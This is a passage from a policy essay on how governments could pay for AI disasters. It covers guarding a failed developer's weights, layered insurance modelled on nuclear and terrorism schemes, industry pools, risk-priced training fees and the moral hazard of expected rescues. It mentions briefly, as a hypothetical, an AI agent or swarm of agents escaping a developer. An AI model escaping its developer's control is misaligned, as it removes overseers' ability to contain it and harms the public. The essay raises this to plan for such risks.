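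Someone would also need to guard the bankrupt developer's weights. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic oil in breach of state safety law. But that protection depends on a law that covers the hazard. Without one for AI, a trustee would mostly try to raise money for creditors, and the highest offer for the weights might come from a careless buyer.

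American hazardous-waste facilities must show in advance that they can pay for a safe closure. A similar rule could require a frontier developer to put enough money in trust to guard its weights, cancel its agents' passwords and preserve its records for a year. If that cost $50 million, the developer would have to deposit that amount while it still had the money. This would reduce the orphan share without waiting for a court to make someone else pay.

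Recovering the cost of a larger clean-up would raise harder questions about who is responsible. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's published model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is fairly clearly liable, but the law has not settled what the American developer owes. Joint and several liability would let the state pursue whichever company it could reach. It could also make a developer pay for a customer's recklessness, as Superfund can make one company pay for waste that another left behind.

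### Paying before the harm

State-funded remediation can't reverse deaths, recall published model weights that others have copied, or make people forget instructions for building a weapon. Superfund partly addresses contamination it can't remove through long-term groundwater monitoring and limits on access, which NGWA reports were still in place at ten sites in the latest round of deletions and proposed deletions. The equivalent for dangerous AI knowledge would be to protect what people might use it to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing vulnerable software.

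State-funded protection is worth far more before an attack than after one, when public money can only limit further harm. Even for damage that a state could repair, early spending can be cheaper. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same vulnerable program, and updating it costs $2,000 per hospital, or $20 million in total. An attack would hit a fifth of them, and the clean-up would cost $500,000 per affected hospital, or $1 billion in total. If the update stops the attack, its expected savings exceed its cost when the chance of an attack is above 2%, even without counting patient deaths.

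Hardening also helps against criminals who switch to a foreign or open-weight model after officials shut down the one they were using.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent two years running the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used free software. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The teams had to publish their tools, so any volunteer can use them, although attackers can too. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the 18 real flaws are better evidence that the method works.

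Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners, for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Such research is a good candidate for public money because any developer can use the results, so a single company would capture only part of the benefit. The American government's AI Action Plan, published the same month, proposed a centre to share warnings about AI-related threats with the operators of critical infrastructure.

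Governments can easily neglect spending on remediation because its successes are invisible. Security teams around the world rely on the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software flaws. In April 2025, for example, the contract that funds the programme came within a day of expiring before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended it.

### Why taxpayers should pay for a private mistake

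It seems unfair for taxpayers to pay when a developer fails, since its shareholders keep the profit when it succeeds. Tran asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private technological risk when the technology, unlike vaccines, does not clearly produce a public good. The objection is strongest when a rich developer's carelessness caused the damage. Such a company should pay, and it may take less care if it expects the state to pay instead.

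People in danger usually can't wait for a court to decide who is responsible. In England, residents spent almost two years in blocks with Grenfell-type cladding while the government waited for private landlords to act. An escaped agent could spread much further in two days. The state can pay first and recover the money for taxpayers later, as the US government can under Superfund. It can charge interest, multiply the bill for a company that refused an order, and claim part of the value of the cleaned land. Since 2002 it has also been able to claim from an innocent buyer some of the increase in a property's value that the clean-up produced.

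The same principle could apply to a failed AI developer. If public money kept its weights safe and its services running until a buyer took over, the state should have first claim on the sale price, ahead of shareholders and ordinary lenders.

Hardening needs different funding because nobody has yet done anything wrong. A levy of 0.5% on frontier developers with combined revenues of $100 billion would raise $500 million a year, and developers would pay for a danger that their products help to create. Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones, and some of the cost would reach customers, as the chemical industry says of the Superfund tax. General taxation should pay part, because hardening also protects people from ordinary criminals and foreign spies. The levy should start before the first disaster, unlike England's, which arrived nine years after the Grenfell fire. It should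 also have no expiry date, because the Superfund tax lapsed while more than a thousand sites still needed work.

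## The state as insurer of last resort

A levy can fund repairs to vulnerable software, but some accidents and attacks will still hurt people, and the developer responsible may owe them more than it can pay. Insurers normally cover such shortfalls by collecting premiums from many clients and paying the few who cause or suffer a loss. If a loss is too large for private insurers and the industry to cover together, the state can pay the rest as insurer of last resort.

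### Why private insurers withdraw

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, like house fires in different towns, the insurer expects 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough. Suppose instead that all 10,000 clients rely on the same AI model and each loses $1 million when it fails. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now owes nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $10 billion in the other, so it needs about 77 times as much money to cover the same average loss.

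The AI market resembles the second case. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

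Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there is little loss history for AI. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set premiums. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, an insurer using last year's claims is pricing agents that now handle tasks eight times as long. The report recommends pricing from tests of the current system instead. That should work for common mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but tests are much less informative about a disaster that has never happened.

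The loss may also be too large for private insurers. Trout and colleagues think insurers could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but direct health losses from Covid-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. Insurers can pass some risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. These bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full sum in advance, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

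Insurers can cause further damage by withdrawing cover suddenly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Banks often required terrorism cover for loans, so major building projects stopped, and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. The same could happen with AI. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI, and some insurers have started to write exclusions.

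### Who pays after a nuclear accident

American utilities would not build nuclear plants in the 1950s because one accident could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits their liability for an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, administers the scheme. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

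If an accident costs more than the $500 million covered by private insurance, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing into the pool until an accident happens. The pool would provide about $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge would bring the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners have to pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years, and some victims might have to wait.

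The owners owe nothing above that limit. Congress must decide whether to provide more, and the act specifies no source for the money. Trout and colleagues call the government the scheme's third layer, which makes public compensation sound more certain than it is. In 2011 three reactors at Fukushima in Japan released radiation, causing more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count separately towards the industry's share, and victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

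The private insurance layer has worked well on a small scale. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has been costly enough to draw on the industry layer, so nobody knows how reliably reactor owners would pay into it.

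The scheme also has a gap, because reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the industry layer. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would produce 462 megawatts but need at most $74 million of private cover, and the government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. If Congress copied this design for AI and set the threshold by the computing power used to train each model, a developer with many smaller models might similarly avoid contributing to the industry layer.

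### Terrorism cover that has never paid

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) in response to the withdrawal of terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, though their clients need not buy it, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack.

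Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the Treasury Secretary must first certify an attack as terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. An attack that costs insurers $5 million or less does not qualify. Federal payments begin only if certified attacks cost the industry more than $200 million in a year. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the act covers, and the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. The insurers and the Treasury together pay no more than $100 billion a year.

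For example, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $1.2 billion in losses has a deductible of $200 million. The Treasury pays $800 million of the remaining $1 billion, so the insurer bears $400 million in all.

The Treasury later recovers money through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. If this insurer's losses were the only ones, the law would require the Treasury to collect 140% of its outlay, or $1.12 billion. However, the amount it must collect falls as the industry's own share of the losses grows, and could be zero after a very large attack. The Treasury may collect more, but it doesn't have to. Trout and colleagues call TRIA a straight subsidy. That description fits the largest attacks better than smaller ones, because policyholders would more than repay the government after a smaller attack.

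The US terrorism risk insurance programme has never had to pay a claim, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026). It may still have helped by giving insurers the confidence to sell cover. Its certification step is a weakness, though, because policyholders can be left uncertain while officials decide whether an attack counts as terrorism. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

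Congress meant TRIA to be temporary but has renewed it four times, most recently until 31 December 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to the end of 2034 and to raise the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both versions ran for seven years but differed on key thresholds, so the renewal was not yet law as of 29 September (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

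TRIA would not cover most AI accidents, because an attack qualifies only if people committed it to coerce the public or the government. It might cover the sabotage of a power station by terrorists using AI, but it would not cover damage caused by a swarm of agents that escaped from a developer by mistake.

### A $40 billion loss and five developers

Suppose Congress has copied the nuclear scheme for AI but also promised public money for damage above the scheme's limit, and an AI disaster causes $40 billion of damage. Private insurers pay the first $0.5 billion. The AI industry pays the next $13 billion, roughly the most the nuclear industry could have been charged before the latest increases. The state pays the remaining $26.5 billion, or about $200 for every American household.

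The industry's share is a far heavier burden if only a few companies split it. The table assumes that the industry must pay the full $13 billion even if some members can't pay their part.

| | Share per reactor, with 95 reactors | Share per company, with five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | $137 million | $2.6 billion |
| One member can't pay | $138 million | $3.25 billion |
| Three members can't pay | $141 million | $6.5 billion |

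A developer's share is 19 times a reactor's, but the companies that own the reactors pay the bills, and some own many. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, runs about 20 reactors, so it could owe about $2.7 billion, roughly as much as a developer. The nuclear pool is therefore more concentrated than the number of reactors suggests. It is still safer than a pool of five developers, because one bankruptcy would usually remove a smaller part of the money.

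Pooling makes each member's bill more predictable but does not reduce the average loss. It works best with many members whose losses are unrelated. The next table shows how much an equal-share pool reduces the typical swing in a member's yearly bill (its standard deviation), compared with each member bearing its own losses. A correlation of 0 means that members' losses are unrelated, and 1 means that they always rise and fall together.

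| Members | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 23% |
| 95 | 90% | 29% |

If members' losses have a correlation of 0.5, expanding a risk pool from five members to 95 hardly reduces the risk each one bears. AI developers train their models in similar ways and depend on much of the same software, so one flaw could affect several of them. A disaster might also reduce all their incomes just when they had to pay for the damage. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time, and a government might likewise stop other AI developers from running similar models.

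Congress could reduce this danger by collecting the industry's share in advance. If each of the five developers paid $260 million a year for ten years, the fund would reach $13 billion before interest, and a developer that later went bankrupt would already have contributed. If the disaster came early, the fund would be too small and the state would have to lend it the difference.

### Charging for danger before training

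*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government sell compulsory insurance directly to developers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a set level of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods). An agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each disaster was. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the experts put its chance at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion, and a developer that halved the chance could save $500 million.

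Developers would want to understate the danger. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose 35% of experts say a training run is dangerous, when on average they had predicted 20% would. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "dangerous" scores ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, and "not dangerous" scores ln(0.65/0.80), or −0.21. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it think it is. They therefore expect others to underestimate how common their view is, so answering honestly gives them the best expected score. This works only if most of the others are honest too.

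Trout would have independent experts heavily outnumber developers, and might ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. But the developer would still have a reason to exaggerate the risk from its rivals. The scheme would also impose heavy fines for collusion and reward whistleblowers.

The fee has to depend on how carefully each company manages its risks. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees because the government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, which gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. The sample survey question in the AI proposal has a similar flaw because it covers the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the survey also covers each developer's safeguards, careful and careless companies would pay the same fee.

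Some of the fees would support safety research through a matching rule called quadratic financing. To find a project's total funding, the government takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. If five developers each give $1 million, the project gets $25 million, of which the government provides $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that several companies find useful, but they could abuse it by agreeing to support one another's projects. Trout acknowledges that both this rule and the survey method need more testing.

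The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a different way to charge developers before a catastrophe. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. The proposal needs no new agency, but Trout doubts that juries could estimate the risk consistently and thinks companies might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. It also works only if a smaller accident happens first.

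### When a rival's mistake becomes everyone's bill

Insurers can act as private regulators by inspecting clients, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst. But insurance also leaves clients with less to lose, so they may take less care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. This is most likely for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, who can't punish the maker of a bad product by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can.

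Trout concludes that frontier developers should have to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. With several insurers, one might win business by underpricing the risk or overlooking poor safeguards. The mandate would bar a developer from using a captive insurer that it alone owns, since the risk would stay within the company. Like any compulsory industry body, the mutual could shut out newcomers, so the government would need to hear appeals from developers it refused to insure.

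Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed a related scheme, shared residual liability, in a 2025 paper. Trout and colleagues explain that if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer responsible, the rest of the industry would pay what that developer could not. Suppose a developer causes $40 billion of damage and has $0.5 billion of insurance and $10 billion in assets. Its four rivals would owe the remaining $29.5 billion, or about $7.4 billion each, unless the law capped their share. In the equal-share pool, by contrast, the developer at fault pays only $2.6 billion of the industry layer, and its rivals pay the other $10.4 billion even if the developer at fault could afford more. Residual liability does more to deter carelessness because the developer at fault pays before its rivals do.

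Both designs give rivals a reason to watch each other. If one developer's poor security adds a percentage point to the yearly chance of a $13 billion bill, it costs each rival in the equal-share pool an expected $26 million a year, and each would gain by spending up to that amount to fix the problem. The owner of one reactor in a pool of 95 would gain only $1.4 million from a similar improvement at another reactor. Having few developers makes their pool less stable but gives each member more reason to police it. They might still free-ride on one another's inspections, so the mutual should hire the inspectors and charge every member.

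Nuclear power offers some evidence that companies will do this. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout and colleagues also say that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the plants themselves, has played an important part in the industry's self-regulation. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the subject *Hostages of Each Other*. But Congress had made operators share the cost of an accident since 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, and at only $5 million per reactor. Fear of another accident and of stricter regulation probably did more to start the inspections than the shared bill did.

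Reactor operators also had fewer trade secrets to protect. They used similar designs and mostly sold electricity in different places, so an inspector from another plant was seldom a competitor. An AI inspector may need to see an unreleased model, and even an investigation after an accident can require access to trade secrets. A mutual could protect those secrets by telling members only each developer's premium, but a sudden rise in one company's premium might still reveal that it had built something powerful.

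Trout's survey would protect secrets better than inspections would, because a developer could report how risky it thought a model was without explaining why. But nobody could check the developer's reasoning. Inspectors could find a specific fault and make the developer repair it, which the survey could not do, so the survey would be more useful for setting prices than for preventing accidents.

### What the public would get for its money

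Trout and colleagues' report combines several of these ideas in one layered insurance scheme. Ordinary insurers would pay first, and a mutual owned by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and the government would provide further cover. In return for its backing, the government could charge premiums and require better security and more openness. It could also give insurers summary scores that no private tester could produce, based on secret tests of whether models help people build weapons.

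Tran's objection to spending public money on private risks applies to insurance as well as to clean-up. According to Tran, few scholars want the state to underwrite AI harms entirely, except where it is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. Defining an "AI incident" and deciding who should pay for it would also be hard. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator liable, but the company deploying an AI model may be a small business that could never pay for the damage. Trout would make the developer liable instead.

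Trout answers the objection about public money by arguing that governments already provide this cover for free. They can't credibly promise to abandon victims after a major disaster or to let a critical industry collapse, so they may as well charge for the risk beforehand. The argument is persuasive about protecting victims but less so about protecting developers, because a government can compensate people who were hurt while making the company pay all it can and letting it fail. Congress could adopt that rule for AI instead of copying the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what a nuclear operator owes.

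The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a disaster is. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the state must pay $26.5 billion, free cover is worth $2.65 million a year to the whole industry. At 1 in 100, it is worth $265 million. For AI, nobody knows which figure is closer, so the state should often review the price it charges. Trout also wants the state's role to have an expiry date, or responsibility to pass gradually to private companies. Expiry dates have done little to end the older schemes. Congress first passed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years, and the act's authority to cover new reactors now runs until the end of 2065.

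### Losses that no policy can cover

Insurance pays only if claimants are alive, a court or claims office can judge their losses, and the payer still has money. Losses of $10 trillion from a pandemic would equal about two years of federal tax revenue. The government could borrow to compensate people, but many lenders would have suffered losses too. An attack that disabled banks and courts could leave people with valid claims unable to collect for months.

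Trout concedes that governments, like companies, could not pay for human extinction. They could still charge developers a fee before training a model that carried some risk of it, which might discourage the most dangerous runs. The fee would work only as a tax, because nobody would survive to make a claim.

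## How the prospect of a backstop changes private care

A backstop can change how companies behave years before a government uses it. Developers may take more precautions if they fear an order to stop, and fewer if they expect a rescue. One law can have both effects. A power to take over a failing AI company, for example, would worry its managers, who might lose their jobs, and reassure its lenders, who might get their money back.

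### Acting first to avoid a mandate

Governments often tell an industry to fix a problem itself or face a law. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled this bargain for pollution. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement. If the firm refuses, legislators may impose a rule. The firm accepts if the agreement's cost is no more than the rule's cost multiplied by the chance that the rule will pass.

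In the four-firm example, a delay costs each firm 3. Suppose that a mandate would cost each firm 6, because officials would apply it less flexibly, and that it would follow with probability *q* if a voluntary agreement failed. A firm whose refusal would sink the agreement can expect refusal to cost it 6*q*. It joins when 3 ≤ 6*q*, so *q* must be at least one half. (This leaves out the firm's own expected loss from a disaster, which would give it another reason to join.)

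A weaker threat produces a weaker agreement. If *q* is 25%, the state can ask each firm for a delay costing at most 1.5. Suppose such a delay is half as long as the mandate would require and removes half the danger. Four of these delays would reduce the public's expected loss by 40. Holding out for the mandate would give the state a one-in-four chance of reducing it by 80, an expected reduction of 20. Both sides therefore prefer the agreement, although a mandate certain to pass would reduce the loss by twice as much.

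The working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) finds that some voluntary agreement between a regulator and a single firm always benefits both, and that the firm generally cleans up more as legislation becomes more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level of cleanup that is best for society, but it may not.

Companies can also lobby to lower *q*. If they cut it from 60% to 40%, the most the state can ask of each firm falls from 3.6 to 2.4, so the lobbying is worth up to 1.2 to each of them. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models this as a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. It still concludes that an agreement leaves society better off and is more efficient than the quota legislators had threatened. These conclusions may not hold for an industry whose opponents have far less money.

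### When somebody else will keep the bargain

A firm has much less reason to join a voluntary agreement if the agreement will survive without it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't make the cut themselves. Each unit a firm cuts costs it more than the one before.

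| | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut 2 units | $96 | $96 |
| A cuts 4 units, B cuts none | $84 | $100 |
| Neither volunteers, so both face the tax, cut 2 units and pay $32 | $64 | $64 |

If A is going to make the whole cut, B earns most by doing nothing. A still prefers this to the tax, because it earns $84 by making the cut and would earn $64 under the tax. The industry therefore meets its target with one firm making the whole cut. This is wasteful, because the firms earn $184 in total and would have earned $192 by sharing the cut. With a stricter target of 12 units, the lone firm would earn $36 whether it made the whole cut or let the tax take effect, so both firms might refuse to volunteer.

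Suppose there are four firms and the same logic applies. The state wants a fixed amount of safety work that costs 12 in total, however many firms share it, and a mandate would again cost each firm 6.

| Firms sharing the work | Cost to each | Chance of a mandate needed to keep them in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 6 | 100% |

Past a certain point, a higher chance of a mandate allows more free-riding. If the chance is 55%, three firms would not carry on without the fourth, so all four have to join. If it is 80%, three firms would carry on, and the fourth can leave safely.

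When one polluter leaves the cuts to others, the problem is mostly one of fairness and cost, because it makes little difference which factory cuts a given kilogram. Leaving the work to others matters more in AI, because three developers delaying for longer does not make a fourth developer's model any safer. The EU's code of practice was open to this problem, since one company's refusal to sign did not trigger the Commission's fallback power.

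A legislature could let the mandate take effect if any large developer stayed out of the agreement. Any one developer's refusal would then end the agreement, and each would join if it thought the mandate likely enough. But this would also let a single developer trigger the mandate for all the others, and some might want to.

### A penalty that every firm pays

When farm chemicals pollute a river, officials can measure the pollution but often can't tell which farm it came from. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every suspected polluter according to the total. Segerson (1988) is the journal version. If *x* is the pollution in the river and *X* is the limit, farm *i* pays

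*tᵢ*(*x* − *X*) + *kᵢ* when *x* is above *X*, and *tᵢ*(*x* − *X*) otherwise.

The bill grows with the excess at rate *tᵢ*, and *kᵢ* is a fixed penalty for any excess. Below the limit, the formula gives a negative number, so the farm receives a credit. The regulator can set either *tᵢ* or *kᵢ* to zero and rely on the other.

Each farm pays its own bill rather than a share of a common one, which stops free-riding. Suppose each of the four AI firms must pay 20 if the disaster happens. Releasing a model without a delay raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, so it adds 1 to the firm's expected penalty. That equals the difference between the 3 a delay costs and the 2 it saves, so any higher penalty makes the firm delay whatever its rivals do. If the firms instead shared a single penalty of 20, releasing without a delay would add only 0.25 to each firm's expected bill, and they would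 all do it.

The penalties can add up to far more than the disaster costs. To make each firm weigh all the harm its release may do, the law would have to charge each one 520, or 2,080 in all, for a disaster that costs 560. Few firms could pay that, and a firm that expects to go bankrupt will ignore any amount beyond what it can pay. An AI law would therefore do better to tie the penalty to a warning sign, such as the number of serious incidents across the industry in a year.

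Segerson names several drawbacks of collective penalties. A farm may have to pay because of bad weather or a neighbour's carelessness. The regulator needs to estimate each farm's costs and its effect on the river, and a scheme with penalties alone can't compensate a farm that does more than its share. A collective penalty for AI companies would also give them all a reason not to report incidents. Segerson's regulator can sample the water, but an AI regulator learns about many incidents from the companies, so independent evaluators should be in place before such a penalty is introduced.

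Segerson and Wu (2006) combined a voluntary approach with the threat of a collective tax. They found that polluters could then choose the cheapest way to meet the target. Whether this was the only stable outcome depended on the tax's design and on whether the government could apply it retroactively. Retroactive charges probably help because a firm can't profit from stalling until the tax begins.

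### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call the threat of state intervention behind private rule-making the "shadow of hierarchy". *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) draws together European case studies of this threat, including two on recycling. The plastics industry regulated itself to avoid a law, and the paper industry did so to avoid a stricter one. The European Commission then did not monitor the schemes strictly or punish poor results. The plastics scheme worked badly, while the paper scheme did better because market incentives favoured recycling, presumably since mills could use the old paper.

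A threat of legislation can get a scheme started and then disappear once the scheme exists. Héritier and Eckert, who carried out the recycling study, observe in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008) that control was weak once the industries had pre-empted legislation. A similar example comes from AI, in a period with little threat of a law. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but later left the team with 1% to 2%, according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026).

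The threat of legislation is also weaker when the government is divided. Héritier and Lehmkuhl say the threat of recycling laws was less credible because the European Commission's environment department wanted them while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation. American AI developers have seen a similar division, with members of Congress drafting emergency powers while the president rejected a slowdown.

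These cases are few, and not all of them fit the pattern. In competition policy, Héritier and Lehmkuhl attribute better results to the Commission's own efforts to protect its authority rather than to any threat it faced. Employers and unions negotiating at European level depended heavily on the shadow of hierarchy but still often reached deadlock.

### A threat that worked and never came true

*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) allows a more direct comparison between the threat of regulation and a voluntary programme. It followed 199 American metal-finishing plants, 65 of which had joined the programme. The EPA proposed limits on the industry's waste water in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. Meanwhile, it ran the voluntary programme, which gave plants free advice and audits if they committed to goals such as halving their metal emissions by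 2002.

Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 7% at plants that joined the programme and by 56% at plants that did not. This comparison is biased against the programme because a few very dirty plants, which had more to cut, dominated the second group. After allowing for such differences, Brouhle and colleagues found that the programme achieved little, if anything, over the whole period, although members made greater progress than other plants in its later years. The threat of regulation was associated with significant cuts by both members and non-members.

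The evidence that the threat changed plants' behavior is correlational. The researchers measured each plant's exposure by the share of its releases that the proposed rule would cover, and they used air emissions although the rule concerned water. The same processes often cause both. Still, plants seem to have responded to a rule that never applied to them. In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishing after calculating that half of the independent workshops would close under the rule. An industry that has seen one proposed rule dropped may take the next one less seriously.

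Companies can also use voluntary measures to remove the threat of regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2017). Hearing about fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September could have this effect, since it sets no joint limit on AI development but has broad support within the industry.

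In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, news of a corporate change could also increase support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics. Even when self-regulation works, it can postpone a better outcome. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, it saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

Arbel thought in April 2026 that American politicians were reluctant to impose AI mandates, and proposed rewards instead, such as tax credits for safety research and preference in government contracts. Rewards work without a credible threat, and each company earns them separately. In the four-firm example, a credit worth more than 1 would make every firm delay, regardless of what the others did. But Arbel admits that officials may struggle to tell safety research from ordinary product development. The Hugging Face attack and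 the November elections have also probably both made a mandate more likely since April.

### Expecting a rescue

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described what he called the Samaritan's dilemma. A charitable person prefers to help somebody in need, whatever that person did beforehand. Someone who knows this has less reason to look after himself. The Samaritan may threaten to withhold help next time, but when next time comes she will still prefer to give it.

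Suppose hospitals and banks depend on an AI developer that has just caused an expensive accident. Rescuing the company would cost the public 10, and letting its service stop would cost 50. Officials may have promised not to rescue it, but breaking that promise would now save the public 40. The developer could predict this before the accident. Trout calls the result "charity hazard", meaning that the prospect of public help limits what a company can lose and so weakens its reason to take care.

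In the four-firm example, delay saves a firm 2, which is 5% of the 40 it would lose in a disaster. If the state will bear half of that loss, delay saves the firm only 1. Firms acting alone were already releasing on time, so their behavior doesn't change, but the backstop makes them less likely to agree to delay together. When all four release, each now expects to lose 4 instead of 8, so a binding agreement to delay is worth 1 to each firm instead of 5. If the state bore more than 62.5% of the loss, the firms would not want the agreement.

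When one careless firm can cause the whole disaster, an expected rescue also raises the confidence firms need in one another. Without a rescue, each of four firms has to be about 72% sure that each of the others will delay before it will delay itself. If the state bears half its loss, it has to be about 91% sure.

Most of the empirical evidence that a backstop changes private care comes from banking. In 2001 Germany agreed to end state guarantees for its savings banks after a legal challenge. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared these banks with German banks that had never had the guarantees. The savings banks responded by cutting off credit to their riskiest borrowers, and the other banks did not. This is fairly strong evidence because the savings banks did not choose to lose their guarantees.

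In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis, especially where institutions were weak. Because countries differ in many other ways, this is limited evidence that the insurance caused the crises. The pattern suggests that supervision can offset much of the harm. Deposit insurance also helps prevent runs, because depositors who feel safe don't rush to withdraw their money.

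Moral hazard may be milder for the worst AI disasters than for bank failures. A bank's managers can worry less about a loss that the state will cover, but a developer's own staff could die in such a disaster, and the state can't compensate them for that.

### Making a rescue cost something

The state can rescue the public without being generous to the company. The table shows several ways to limit the damage when the state would otherwise bear half of a firm's loss of 40.

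| Rule | What delay saves the firm | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| The state bears half the loss | 1 | Everywhere, if the aim is more care |
| Owners pay the first 30 | 1.5 | The owners may not have 30 |
| The state pays half and expects to recover 80% of it | 1.8 | Recovery takes years, and a bankrupt firm pays little |
| The state pays half and removes the managers | 1 for shareholders, more for managers | The managers may be rich already, or hard to replace |
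| The state pays half, but only for firms that delayed | 2 to 5, depending on how many rivals release | Officials may rescue a careless firm anyway |

A rescue with the right conditions, such as those in the last rule, can make firms more careful than they would be with no rescue. If the other three firms release, a firm that also releases expects to lose 8 from a disaster. If it delays, the chance of disaster falls to 15% and the state would cover half its loss, so it expects to lose only 3. Delaying therefore reduces its expected loss by 5, which is more than the 3 that delay costs. As more firms delay, disaster becomes less likely and the promise of help is worth less, so two or three of the four firms would delay under this rule, but not all of them.

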